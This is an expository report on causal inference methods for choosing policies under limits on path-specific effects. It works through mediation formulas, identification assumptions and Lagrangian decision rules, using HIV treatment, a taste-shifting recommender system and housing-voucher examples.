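# Choosing the best policy under limits on path-specific causal effects

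## Policies, causal paths and path-specific effects

A decision can affect an outcome through several causal paths, and the people responsible for it may accept some of those paths and object to others. A path-specific effect is the part of a decision's effect that occurs through chosen paths. Choosing a policy under limits on such effects means finding the best rule for acting when effects along certain paths must be zero or stay within a bound. The tools come from causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened under different actions, and especially from mediation analysis, which divides an effect among its paths.

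HIV treatment is a typical case. Antiretroviral drugs are effective, but many patients do not take them as prescribed, partly because the drugs are toxic. A regimen can therefore fail because its chemical effect is weak or because patients skip doses of drugs that would have worked. Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) point out that outcomes in patient records, such as the Nigerian ones they use in *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, reflect both the drugs' chemical effect and adherence. They look for the treatment rule with the best chemical effect, supposing adherence stayed at the level it would have under some easier regimen.

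A recommender system, which picks the videos or articles a person sees next, raises a similar difficulty. It can gain clicks by finding items that suit the person's current tastes, or by changing those tastes, for example by showing so much of one kind of item that the person comes to want more of it. An operator who welcomes better matching but objects to changing people's tastes needs a way to separate the two effects on clicks.

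### Policies and their value

A policy is a rule f that maps the information X available about a case, such as a patient's age and medical history or a user's past viewing, to a value f(X) of the action A. The outcome Y is measured on a scale where more is better, so it also serves as the utility. Y(a) is the outcome a case would have if the action were a, whatever action it actually received. The value of f is the expected utility if f handled every case, written E[Y(f(X))], where E is the average over all cases.

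In the ordinary version of the problem, the goal is to find the policy with the highest value. Often the analyst has only records of past decisions and cannot try out a new policy. Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) explain in *Learning Optimal Fair Policies* that the search then requires reasoning about outcomes under decisions that nobody made, which needs assumptions that connect those outcomes to the records.

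An effect is relative to a default action, called the reference action and written a', such as the easier regimen or the ranking that the recommender already uses. The total effect of an action a is E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a')].

### Holding a path at its reference level

In a causal graph, each variable is a point and each direct influence is an arrow. The simplest graph of interest has arrows from A to Y, from A to M, from M to Y, and from X to all three. M is a mediator, a variable that the action changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Adherence is a mediator in the HIV case, and taste is one in the recommender case. The arrow from A to Y is the direct path. "Direct" means only that the graph shows nothing in between, so a drug's direct effect may still involve dozens of chemical steps.

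A controlled direct effect isolates the direct path by fixing the mediator at one level for everybody and varying the action. It describes a world in which someone sets the mediator, which is often not the situation of interest. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013, originally from 2001) gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only together with aspirin. The drug has an effect if aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, but none if aspirin stays at zero, as it would for this patient without the drug. The second result is the relevant one if the drug's maker wants to know whether the drug would still help once the headaches that prompt the aspirin are gone.

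Fixing variables also cannot isolate an indirect effect. Holding the mediator M fixed blocks the path through M, but isolating the indirect effect would require blocking the direct arrow from A to Y, which has no variable on it to fix.

The nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a')) solves this problem. It is the outcome if the action were a while the mediator took the value it would have had under a'. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) traces the idea to work by Robins and Greenland. Each case keeps its own value of M(a'), so a patient who would have taken every dose of the easy regimen counts as taking every dose of the hard one. When the two actions are the same, Y(a, M(a)) is just Y(a).

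### The formula and a worked example

Under assumptions that come below, the average of this quantity is identified, meaning that one can compute it from the distribution of the available data. With one mediator the formula is

E[Y(a, M(a'))] = Σ E[Y | a, M, X] · p(M | a', X) · p(X), summed over all values of X and M.

From right to left, the formula's factors are the frequency of each kind of case X, the distribution of the mediator in such cases under the reference action, and the average outcome in those cases under the action of interest at each value of the mediator. The formula averages these outcomes over the mediator and then over X. Ordinary records contain all three factors. For a policy, f(X) replaces a in the outcome factor, and the formula gives the value of f with the mediator kept as it would be under the reference action.

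This example applies the formula to the recommender, using invented numbers. Let A=0 be the old ranking and A=1 a new one, let M=1 mean that a user's tastes have shifted, and let Y be clicks per day. The example omits X to keep the arithmetic short.

| Ranking | Chance that tastes shift | Mean clicks, tastes unshifted (M=0) | Mean clicks, tastes shifted (M=1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old (A=0) | 0.2 | 2 | 6 |
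| New (A=1) | 0.6 | 4 | 10 |

The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.8 clicks under the old ranking and 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 under the new one. The nested quantity weights the clicks under the new ranking by the tastes under the old one, so E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2.

The total effect is 7.6 − 2.8 = 4.8 clicks. The increase from 2.8 to 5.2 comes from changing the ranking while holding tastes fixed, so the direct effect is 2.4 clicks. The increase from 5.2 to 7.6 comes from letting tastes change as well, so the indirect effect is also 2.4 clicks. The controlled direct effect is 2 clicks if no one's tastes shift and 4 if everyone's do. The natural direct effect of 2.4 is the average of these two, weighted by how common each taste is under the old ranking.

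The indirect effect can also be computed from the same table by keeping the old ranking and giving each user the tastes that the new ranking would have produced. The average is then E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 6 = 4.4, which is 1.6 above the old ranking's average of 2.8. The indirect effect is now 1.6 rather than 2.4 because action and mediator interact. The new ranking shifts the tastes of an extra 40 percent of users in both calculations, but a shift in taste adds 4 clicks under the old ranking and 6 under the new. Steen and Vansteelandt describe a three-way split that keeps the interaction separate, which here gives 2.4 direct, 1.6 indirect and 0.8 for the interaction.

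Definitions of the indirect effect differ. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) holds the action at 1, which gives 2.4, and notes that one can equally hold it at 0. Pearl holds the action at its reference value, which gives 1.6. His direct and indirect effects then add up to 4.0, while the total effect is 4.8. He shows that the total always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change, from the new action back to the old. In linear models, his direct and indirect effects add up to the total.

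The choice of definition can determine whether a policy meets a limit. If the effect through taste is capped at 2 clicks, the new ranking meets the cap under Pearl's definition, which gives 1.6, but exceeds it under the textbook's, which gives 2.4. Pearl's definition measures the clicks that shifted tastes would add if the old ranking stayed, while the textbook's measures the clicks the new ranking would lose if it could no longer shift tastes. Both definitions are valid, so whoever sets the limit has to specify which one applies.

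### What the formula assumes

The formula is only as good as the causal story behind it. That story has several parts:

- Among cases with the same X, no hidden factor influences both the action and the mediator, or both the action and the outcome. Choosing the action at random secures this.
- Among cases with the same X and the same action, no hidden factor influences both the mediator and the outcome.
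- No common cause of mediator and outcome is itself something that the action changes.
- Every mediator value that occurs under the reference action also occurs under the action of interest, for each kind of case. Otherwise the first factor of the formula has no data behind it.
- Once X is given, the mediator value a case would have under a' carries no information about the outcome it would have under a at any fixed level of the mediator. The literature calls this cross-world independence.

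A randomized trial randomizes the action but not the mediator, so the mediator and the outcome can still have a hidden common cause. People overlook this problem most easily because randomization seems to rule it out. Steen and Vansteelandt use a job-search study in which 1,249 unemployed people were invited to workshops and 552 received a booklet of tips. The question was how much of any relief from depression came through finding work. Depression at the start strongly predicts later depression and very likely affects the chances of getting a job as well. An analyst who ignores it would credit re-employment with differences that existed before the workshops began. X therefore has to include starting depression and any other common causes of re-employment and later depression. If one of them was not recorded, the formula still gives an estimate, but there is no reason to trust it.

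In the recommender example, spare time could confound the relationship between taste shifts and clicks. Suppose users with long idle evenings are more prone to shifts in taste and also click more on anything. The gap of 6 clicks between shifted and unshifted users would then be partly due to spare time, and the figure of 2.4 would overstate the new ranking's effect on clicks through taste.

### An outcome that no experiment shows

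Cross-world independence differs from the other assumptions because no experiment on the action and the mediator can test it. Y(1, M(0)) is the number of clicks a user would make under the new ranking if they had the tastes they would have under the old one. Observing those tastes requires showing the user the old ranking, but observing clicks under the new ranking requires showing the new one. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, observe that the same person can rarely be given both in sequence, because valid cross-over trials (where each subject gets both treatments in turn) are feasible only in rare settings. Even an experimenter who could set tastes directly would not know which tastes each user would have had under the old ranking.

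A small change to the example makes the formula wrong. Suppose that one user in five has an unrecorded trait, a liking for quarrels, and that under the old ranking these are exactly the users whose tastes shift. Under the new ranking, the trait doesn't affect whose tastes shift, but it does affect clicks. Users with shifted tastes click 14 times a day if they have the trait and 9 times if they don't. Their average is still 0.2 × 14 + 0.8 × 9 = 10, so the table above doesn't change. A trial that randomized the ranking would produce the same averages as before, and so would a trial that somehow randomized ranking and tastes together. The formula still gives 5.2. But the users with M(0)=1 are the ones with the trait, who would click 14 times under the new ranking with shifted tastes, so the true average of Y(1, M(0)) is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 14 = 6.0. The true direct effect is 3.2 and the true indirect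 effect is 1.6.

Robins and colleagues show how this could happen in practice with two hypothetical studies of river blindness. In the first, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug ivermectin. In the second, a trial assigns the drug at random, and participants also have access to a clinic that treats a side effect harmful to the eyes. People differ in how inclined they are to accept medical care. This inclination affects who takes the drug in the first study, and who accepts treatment at the clinic, and therefore their sight, in the second. It doesn't affect both drug-taking and sight within either study, so researchers would find no confounding in the data, even if they went on to randomize everything they had measured. But whether a person would take the drug in the first study is still related to the sight that person would have in the second, so the formula gives the wrong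 answer.

Sometimes a trial can check the formula's prediction. Robins and colleagues discuss Pearl's argument about nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in smoke do not affect blood pressure. Then people who smoke nicotine-free cigarettes live in the mixed world: they are exposed to smoke but have the blood pressure of non-smokers. Once such cigarettes exist, a trial can test the prediction on the people who smoke them. This is possible because the action splits into two components, each of which acts along one path. Whether a new ranking splits in the same way, into a part that matches and a part that shapes tastes, depends on the particular software.

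### Many paths and the recanting witness

With more variables there are more paths, and the ones of interest may be neither the direct path alone nor all the indirect paths together. Pearl's general definition covers any selection of paths. Each variable in the graph is a function of the variables with arrows into it. In a modified model, this function takes the values that result from the new action for arrows on the chosen paths, and the values that would have occurred under the reference action for all other arrows. The path-specific effect is the change in Y that the new action produces in this modified model. With a single mediator, the definition gives the same effects as before, 2.4 for the direct path and 1.6 for the path through tastes.

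Some path-specific effects can be defined but not computed. *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives an example with AZT, a harsh HIV drug. In its graph, AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and both the pneumonia and the antibiotics affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed as it would have been without AZT. We need each patient's pneumonia status with AZT, because pneumonia endangers the patient directly, and the same patient's pneumonia status without AZT, because that determines the antibiotics. Pneumonia would have to take two values at once, so the effect can't be computed. Such a variable is called a recanting witness, by analogy with a witness who withdraws one statement in court and gives another.

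Cross-world independence does not help here. Arguably, a person's mediator under one action is independent of how the outcome responds under another, because different mechanisms produce the two. But pneumonia with AZT and pneumonia without it come from the same mechanism in the same body, so nobody would take them to be independent. The calculation needs the share of patients who would get pneumonia on the drug but not off it, and no trial measures that share.

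Avin and colleagues prove in general that the effect is not identified, even from experiments on every variable, if the action influences some variable along a chosen path and that variable influences the outcome along both a chosen path and an excluded one. In models without hidden common causes, this is the only obstacle to identification. Their example also shows that identification depends on exactly which effect is sought. AZT also causes headaches, which patients treat with painkillers. The effect of AZT on survival if painkiller use stayed as it would have been without AZT is identified, because headaches in the graph affect survival only through painkillers and so need only one value.

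Sometimes the data determine only some of the path-specific effects. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) studies a graph in which the action changes Z, both change the mediator M, and all three change the outcome. Of the four paths from the action to the outcome, the data determine the effects of two under the standard independence assumptions: the direct arrow and the path that runs through M alone. The other two paths both go through Z, one straight on to the outcome and the other through M, and their effects cannot be separated without stronger assumptions. Their sum can still be computed by subtracting the first two effects from the total. The data can therefore show whether a decision complies with a ban on both paths through Z together, but generally not whether it complies with a ban on only one of them.

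## Ignoring a path and bounding the effect along it

An operator who objects to one of a decision's causal paths can build that objection into the search for a policy in several ways, and each leads to a different policy. In the recommender case, with the old ranking as the reference action and tastes as the mediator, the operator could set any of these problems:

- Ignore the path. Find the policy f with the highest E[Y(f(X), M(a'))], which is the average number of clicks if users saw the rankings that f picks but kept the tastes they would have had under the old ranking.
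- Bound the path effect. Find the policy with the highest value E[Y(f(X))] among those that add at most b clicks per user through tastes.
- Bound the mediator. Find the policy with the highest value among those that shift the tastes of at most a given share of users, whatever those shifts do to clicks.

*Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* (2018) gives an early general treatment of ignoring a path, with HIV drugs as its example. It presents such a policy as useful where someone can control adherence and bring it to the reference level. A clinic could do this with a programme that gets patients to take any regimen as faithfully as the easy one. E[Y(f(X), M(a'))] is then the mean outcome that patients will actually have, so a policy that maximizes it is the best policy.

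But in the recommender's case, tastes will shift and nobody will reset them, so E[Y(f(X), M(a'))] describes an imaginary population. Maximizing it removes the reward for shifting tastes, but tastes can still shift. Similarly, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that an AI agent trained to ignore a path has no incentive to influence the variable on it, but may still change that variable as a side effect.

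In *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026) look for the advertisement with the best direct effect, leaving out gains that come through a mediator such as its position on the page. They score each advertisement by the outcome it would have if the mediator were as it would be under a fixed baseline advertisement. Every score therefore depends on the baseline, so an analyst needs good data on it even if nobody would ever choose to run it.

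### A price on the path effect

Ignoring the path and bounding the effect along it look like different kinds of request, but a short derivation shows how closely they are related. Take a yes/no action, with 0 as the reference. For cases of type x, define

DE(x) = E[Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | X = x]

IE(x) = E[Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | X = x].

These are the direct and indirect effects of acting, and they add up to the total effect. Let f(x) be the probability that the policy acts on a case of type x. An ordinary policy uses only 0 and 1, while a policy that draws lots can use anything in between. Compared with never acting, the policy gains

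V(f) = E[f(X) · (DE(X) + IE(X))],

and the part of the gain that comes through the mediator is

P(f) = E[f(X) · IE(X)].

V(f) differs from the value of f only by a constant, the value of never acting, so the same policy maximizes both. Rudolph and Díaz (2021), in *When the ends don't justify the means*, split the total effect of a whole policy the same way, into a part through the mediator and a remainder.

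The operator wants the largest V(f) with P(f) at most b. The standard method is to attach a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to each unit of path effect and maximize

V(f) − λ(P(f) − b) = E[f(X) · (DE(X) + (1 − λ)IE(X))] + λb.

The last term does not depend on the policy. The rest is an average over types, and the choice for one type doesn't affect any other, so the maximum comes from setting f(x) to 1 wherever the bracket is positive and to 0 wherever it is negative. The rule is therefore:

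act if DE(x) + (1 − λ)IE(x) is positive.

If the policy with λ = 0 already meets the bound, λ stays at 0. Otherwise the operator raises λ until the path effect falls to b. Acting and not acting are equally good for types whose score is exactly zero at that λ, so the operator acts on just enough of them, chosen at random, to make P(f) equal b. The resulting policy g is the best one that meets the bound. Any other policy f with P(f) ≤ b has V(f) ≤ V(f) − λ(P(f) − b), because λ(P(f) − b) is zero or negative. Since g maximizes the right-hand side, that side is at most its value for g, which is V(g).

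At λ = 0 the rule is to act whenever the total effect is positive, which is the ordinary optimum. At λ = 1 the indirect effect drops out and the rule is to act whenever DE(x) is positive. This is the policy that ignores the path, because E[Y(f(X), M(0))] equals E[Y(0)] plus E[f(X) · DE(X)]. Ignoring a path is thus the same as fixing λ at 1, which subtracts one click for every click gained through tastes.

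The policy that ignores the path is therefore also the best policy under a bound equal to the path effect it produces. The operator doesn't choose that bound and learns it only afterwards. A stricter limit needs a penalty weight of one or more on the path effect, and a looser one needs a weight of one or less. If ignoring the path lowers the value by some number of clicks compared with the ordinary optimum, it lowers the path effect by at least as many, since otherwise the ordinary optimum would have the larger direct effect.

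With more than two actions, the operator picks for each type the action with the highest

(1 − λ) · E[Y(a) | x] + λ · E[Y(a, M(a')) | x].

When the Lagrange multiplier is between zero and one, this is a weighted average of the outcome that will occur and the outcome that would occur with the mediator at its reference value.

The λ rule has the same form as rules for spending a budget. In *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints*, Cerulli (2026) derives it for a public programme in which treating a person of type x costs c(x). The programme treats a person if their score, the benefit minus λc(x), is positive. If it must also reach a minimum share of the population, everyone's score rises by the same amount. Cerulli's proof allows lotteries and assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints with room to spare. He also shows that lotteries matter little in large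 populations, since the loss per person from ruling them out shrinks to zero as the population grows. His costs are always positive, whereas an indirect effect can be negative, and acting on a case with a negative effect adds to the budget instead of using it up.

### Four groups of users

Suppose the recommender's users fall into four equally large groups according to what they mostly watch, and the operator knows the exact effects of the new ranking on each group. (Uncertain effects come later in the report.) The numbers are invented and are in clicks per user per day.

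| Group | Direct effect | Effect through tastes | Total effect | Acting pays if the price λ is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2 | 1 | 3 | below 3 |
| News | −1 | 4 | 3 | below 0.75 |
| Sport | 1 | 3 | 4 | below 1.33 |
| Cooking | 1 | −2 | −1 | above 0.5 |

The new ranking finds better items for music viewers and changes their tastes a little. It serves news viewers worse, but it makes them want more of what it shows, so they click more. Cooking viewers get better matches but then tire of the subject.

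Without a constraint, the operator gives the new ranking to everyone except the cooking viewers. The gain is (3 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 clicks per user, of which (1 + 4 + 3)/4 = 2.0 come through tastes. If the operator ignores the path, only the direct effects count, so music, sport and cooking viewers get the new ranking and news viewers keep the old one. The gain is then (3 + 4 − 1)/4 = 1.5 clicks per user, of which (1 + 3 − 2)/4 = 0.5 come through tastes. By the argument above, no policy with a path effect of 0.5 or less gains more than 1.5.

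The operator gives up one click per user and reduces the path effect by 1.5. Most of this comes from the news viewers, who gained only because their tastes changed. But the cooking viewers now get a ranking that lowers their clicks by one a day on balance, because the rule doesn't count the two clicks they lose through changes in taste. Ignoring a path means ignoring its harms as well as its benefits. Similarly, Nabi and colleagues remark that some of the more chemically effective HIV drugs are also harder to take, and a rule that ignores adherence will favour such a drug even for patients who will stop taking it.

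If tastes were actually held at their old level, the comparison would reverse. The policy that ignores the path would gain (2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.0, its direct effect. The ordinary optimum would gain only (2 − 1 + 1)/4 = 0.5, because the news viewers would get worse matches with no gain to offset them.

The best policies for other bounds come from raising the price step by step:

| Price λ | Who gets the new ranking | Gain | Effect through tastes |
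|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Music, news, sport | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | All four groups | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 to 1.33 | Music, sport, cooking | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.33 to 3 | Music, cooking | 0.5 | −0.25 |

For a bound between two rows, the operator randomizes within the group whose ranking changes between them. With a bound of 1.0, half the news viewers get the new ranking and the gain is 1.875, compared with 1.5 from ignoring the path. An operator who would accept a path effect of 1.0 therefore gives up gain by ignoring the path, and one who will not accept a path effect of 0.5 can't rely on ignoring it.

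The penalty per unit of path effect is also the rate at which value falls as the bound tightens. Tightening the bound from 2.0 to 1.5 reduces value by half a click for each click of path effect removed, and tightening it from 1.5 to 0.5 reduces value by three quarters of a click. To get from 2.0 to 1.5, the operator extends the new ranking to the cooking viewers, even though they are worse off with it, because their negative path effect offsets the positive effects in other groups.

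### A zero average and who pays for it

With a bound of zero on the effect through tastes, the best policy gives the new ranking to all music viewers, all cooking viewers and a random third of the sport viewers. The effect through tastes is then (1 − 2 + 3/3)/4 = 0, and the gain is (3 − 1 + 4/3)/4 = 0.83. The new ranking still changes the tastes of the music and sport viewers who get it, and the operator still gains clicks from both changes. The average is zero only because the effect through tastes is negative for cooking viewers. They each lose a click overall, and the policy includes them because this offsets the clicks gained through other viewers' tastes. If the operator had to treat everyone in a group alike, the best policy would give the new ranking to the music and cooking viewers, for a gain of 0.5.

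A limit on an average effect can be met even when the effect is large for some individuals. Work on fairness often limits an average. For example, *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) defines the unfair effect of a sensitive attribute on an outcome as the mean difference along the unfair paths, which can be zero when large effects of opposite sign cancel. The same problem can arise when no effect is negative. *Risk-Aware Quantile Learning for Personalized Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) points out that a treatment plan can satisfy a limit on average risk while leaving substantial risk in some subgroups, as long as others carry less. It proposes a separate limit for each subgroup or, more strictly, for each patient profile.

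If the effect through tastes must be zero in each of the four groups, the operator can't use the new ranking, since it has an effect through tastes in all of them. If the effect only has to be zero or negative in each group, the operator could give cooking viewers the new ranking, but they lose by it, so the best policy is still to keep the current ranking for everyone. In both cases the gain falls from 0.83 to zero. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) shows a similar result when a protected attribute must have no path-specific effect on the decision for any type of person. In its admissions example, the only policy that meets this requirement is to admit every applicant with the same probability, however well prepared they are.

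A limit above zero is less drastic, but its effect depends on whether it applies to a group's average or to each user who gets the new ranking. Suppose the limit is one extra click per user through changed tastes in every group. If it applies to the group's average, the operator can give the new ranking to all the music viewers, a quarter of the news viewers and a third of the sport viewers, which gains (3 + 3/4 + 4/3)/4 = 1.27. Yet each news viewer in the chosen quarter makes four extra clicks through changed tastes. If the limit applies to each user who gets the new ranking, only music viewers both meet the limit and benefit, and the gain is 0.75. In either version, one group's unused allowance can't be transferred to another, so there is no longer a single trade-off rate between the gain and the limited effect for the whole population.

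Limiting the effect in every group still limits only averages, because people within a group differ. The music viewers' effect of 1 could be an average of half who gain five clicks through tastes and half who lose three. Recording more about users would allow finer groups, but this helps only as far as the records predict who reacts in which way. Limiting the effect on each individual requires strong assumptions, because nobody can observe the same person's clicks both with and without the shift in tastes.

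### Gains, harms and absolute size

So far, the aim has mostly been to keep the path effect low, which suits an operator who should not profit from changing tastes. In other cases, the objection is to a path effect that is too low. Rudolph and Díaz study Moving to Opportunity, an experiment that offered randomly chosen families in American public housing a voucher for renting on the private market and followed them for 10 to 15 years. Among boys, the voucher slightly reduced adolescent alcohol use on average, but the part of its effect that ran through schools, neighbourhoods and social environment could be harmful. Rudolph and Díaz argue that this kind of indirect harm may be a reason for caution even when the total effect is good, because it may reflect discrimination or more suspensions from school.

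Their method estimates the effect through the mediators for each kind of boy and flags those for whom that effect is harmful. They decline to call this a treatment rule because the flagged boys might still be better off with the voucher. Deciding who should get a voucher would also require considering the direct effect, ethics and cost.

Ignoring the path would be the wrong approach here. Suppose a boy has a direct effect of 3 and an indirect effect of −2, on a scale where more is better. His total effect is 1, but ignoring the path raises his score to 3, so the voucher looks better because its harm isn't counted. An upper limit on the path effect doesn't protect him either, because his indirect effect is already negative. He needs a lower limit, such as requiring P(f) to be at least −b or, better, requiring IE(x) to be at least −b for everyone who gets a voucher.

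An operator who objects to influence in either direction might bound the size of the path effect. Bounding the absolute value of the average, |E[f(X) · IE(X)]|, still lets effects in different groups cancel, and the policy above with a gain of 0.83 satisfies a bound of zero. Bounding the average of the absolute values, E[f(X) · |IE(X)|], prevents this. The rule is then to act if DE(x) + IE(x) − λ|IE(x)| is positive, so a negative effect counts toward the limit just as a positive one does. With a limit of 0.5, the operator gives the new ranking to the music viewers and a third of the sport viewers and gains 1.08, compared with 1.5 under the signed version. The cooking viewers keep the old ranking, which they would prefer. However, setting λ = 1 is no longer equivalent to ignoring the path, because the score then counts a negative indirect effect twice instead of removing it.

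### Which indirect effect to bound

The λ rule depends on measuring the indirect effect with the action in force, as Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)). Pearl's measure keeps the reference action, Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)), and the two can differ widely when action and mediator interact. Suppose the news viewers' clicks, measured relative to the old ranking with old tastes, are −1 under the new ranking with old tastes and 3 under the new ranking with new tastes. Suppose also that new tastes don't change clicks under the old ranking, because it shows none of the items these viewers have come to like. Pearl's indirect effect is then 0, so a total ban on effects through tastes would let the operator give these viewers the new ranking. The other measure is 4, and a ban that used it would prevent the operator from giving them the new ranking.

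Subtracting Pearl's indirect effect from the total effect also leaves a different quantity, Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)). This is the benefit of the new ranking to people whose tastes have already shifted, and it is 3 for the news viewers, whereas ignoring the path gives them −1. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) and *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* both split the total effect in Pearl's way, so an analyst who took an indirect effect from either and penalized it with a weight of one would not get the policy that ignores the path. If the aim is to keep the operator from profiting from shifted tastes, the indirect effect measured with the action in force fits better. Pearl's measure fits an objection to what the shift in taste would do by itself.

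Rudolph and Díaz use a third option, as do Dolmatov and colleagues. They give each person a mediator value drawn at random from similar people under the reference action, instead of the value that person would have had under it. Statisticians call the result an interventional effect. It can be computed without assuming cross-world independence, even when the action changes a common cause of the mediator and the outcome, in which case the ordinary effect cannot be computed.

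The interventional effect differs in meaning from the effect it replaces. In the earlier example of users with an unrecorded liking for quarrels, the true effect through tastes was 1.6, but the formula gave 2.4. The interventional effect is exactly 2.4, because the random draw breaks the link between a user's tastes and their liking for quarrels. A cap of 2 on the interventional effect would therefore rule out the new ranking, while the same cap on the original effect would permit it, even with no estimation error in either case.

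The choice between ignoring a path and bounding the effect along it matters little when the indirect effect IE(x) is close to zero for nearly everyone. Every moderate penalty on that effect then gives nearly the same rule. Dolmatov and colleagues apply their method to 311,474 kidney transplants to study whether a patient should get a kidney from a donor with hepatitis C. They expected part of the effect on survival to come through rejection of the organ, but found that part negligible compared with the direct effect.

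### Limiting the mediator itself

An operator may object to changing people's tastes whether or not it brings any clicks, in which case the limit belongs on the mediator. If D(x) is the extra share of users of type x whose tastes the new ranking would shift, the operator maximizes V(f) with E[f(X) · D(X)] at most some limit, and the rule is to act if DE(x) + IE(x) − λD(x) is positive. The objective includes the clicks gained through changed tastes, and λ is now measured in clicks per person whose tastes change.

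Suppose that D is 50 percent for music viewers, 20 percent for news viewers, 30 percent for sport viewers and 40 percent for cooking viewers. The ordinary optimum shifts the tastes of (50 + 20 + 30)/4 = 25 percent of all users. The policy that ignores the path shifts the tastes of (50 + 30 + 40)/4 = 30 percent, even though it gets fewer clicks from shifting tastes.

Suppose the operator caps the share of people whose tastes shift at 12.5 percent, half its level under the ordinary optimum. News and sport viewers bring the most clicks per person changed, so only they get the new ranking. The gain is (3 + 4)/4 = 1.75. The effect through tastes is also (4 + 3)/4 = 1.75, so the whole gain comes through taste shifts. This policy would satisfy someone who worries about how many people the system changes, but not someone who thinks the operator should not make money by changing tastes.

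Limits of this kind are common in medicine, where the mediator is often a side effect. Fuentes-Vicente, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Policy learning under constraint*, maximize a main outcome while limiting how far the chance of an adverse event can rise above its level with no treatment. Never treating always satisfies this limit. They assume that treatment raises the risk for every type of patient, so decreases in some patients can't offset increases in others, as they could among the cooking viewers. The adverse event need not affect the main outcome.

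In Qiu, Carone and Luedtke (2022), *Individualized treatment rules under stochastic treatment cost constraints*, the action can be encouragement to take a treatment, and the limit applies to the share of people who then take it. Taking the treatment is the mediator through which encouragement is meant to work, and it is limited because treatment is scarce.

Limits can also apply at each stage of a longer treatment. *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls* (2022) compares seven settings of such limits on data from diabetes patients. The rules without limits had the highest estimated reward and the highest risk, and they started every patient on the same insulin regimen. Under one of the limits on the first stage, 50.7 percent of patients started on that regimen, and risk in that stage fell by 10 percent. This first tightening lowered the reward only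 slightly, as it did for the four groups of users, and the reward was still the second highest of the seven.

A limit on the mediator is also much easier to check than a limit on the path effect. The change in M is a total effect, so a trial that randomizes the ranking and measures tastes is enough to estimate it. The trial doesn't have to measure clicks, common causes of tastes and clicks don't bias the estimate, and the effect doesn't involve a nested counterfactual. But the operator must be able to measure tastes and specify how large a change is acceptable.

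Some analysts include a penalty on the mediator in the objective instead of imposing a separate limit. Dolmatov and colleagues subtract a cost, expressed in the same units as the outcome, that depends on the treatment and the mediator's value. An example is the expense of treating side effects. Their formula for ignoring a path through one mediator also evaluates the cost with that mediator at its reference value, so changing the mediator adds no cost. An analyst who wants to disregard the benefits of a side effect but still count the cost of its occurrence has to add a separate penalty based on the value the mediator will actually take.

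## Policies that maximize the effect along permitted paths

An operator who wants to ignore the path through a mediator acts on every case whose direct effect DE(x) is positive. The operator in the example with four groups of users knew those effects in advance, but an analyst usually has to learn the rule from records in which the mediator responded to the action each person received. The analyst may also have to learn several rules at once. For example, a doctor who starts a patient on one HIV drug can switch to another six months later.

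### A value for each arrow

Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect allows different actions along different arrows. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* gives a general definition of a path-specific policy, which assigns rules to the arrows instead of fixed actions. Permitted arrows use the learned rule f(X), and the others use a reference policy, usually one that gives everybody the same action a'. With one mediator and only the direct arrow permitted, the outcome is Y(f(X), M(a')).

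Suppose a doctor chooses a drug A1, observes adherence M1 and health W1 over six months, chooses a second drug A2, and observes adherence M2 and the final outcome Y. Nabi and colleagues use the reference drugs along the direct arrows from drug to adherence, and the learned rules along all the others. W1 is then the health of a patient who got the chosen drug but took it as faithfully as they would have taken the reference drug. M2 is the later adherence, on reference drugs, of a patient with that W1. A drug can therefore still change later adherence by making the patient feel better.

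Under this scheme each variable after the action takes a single value, so no variable becomes a recanting witness. Hidden common causes can still make the effect impossible to identify from the data. The model of Nabi and colleagues allows a hidden common cause that links health at the start, at six months and at the end, such as an aggressive strain of the virus, but not one that links adherence to health.

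Tailoring the action to the case also requires more of the data than comparing two actions that everybody gets. Suppose that a stressful home life makes patients tired at the first visit and prone to skip doses, while a severe infection makes them tired and likely to do badly, and that neither cause is recorded. If the two causes are unrelated, adherence and outcome have no common cause, and the analyst can compute E[Y(a, M(a'))]. But among equally tired patients, those with calm home lives are more likely to have the severe infection, since stress is less likely to explain their tiredness. Within that group, adherence and outcome are therefore related for reasons other than the drug's effect, so the analyst can't work out which drug is best for tired patients. *Personalizing Path-Specific Effects* gives a graph of this kind and proves that the response to a path-specific policy can be identified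 from the data in strictly fewer cases than the response to a fixed pair of actions.

### Q-learning with reweighted records

Q-learning is a standard way to find a sequence of rules, and it starts from the last decision. A regression predicts the final outcome from the drug A and the history H, which is everything on record before the decision:

Q(H, A) = E[Y | A, H].

The best drug for a given history H is the one with the highest prediction, and that prediction becomes V(H), the value of having reached H. A second regression then predicts V from the drug and the history at the previous decision. This procedure, called backward induction, repeats until it reaches the first decision.

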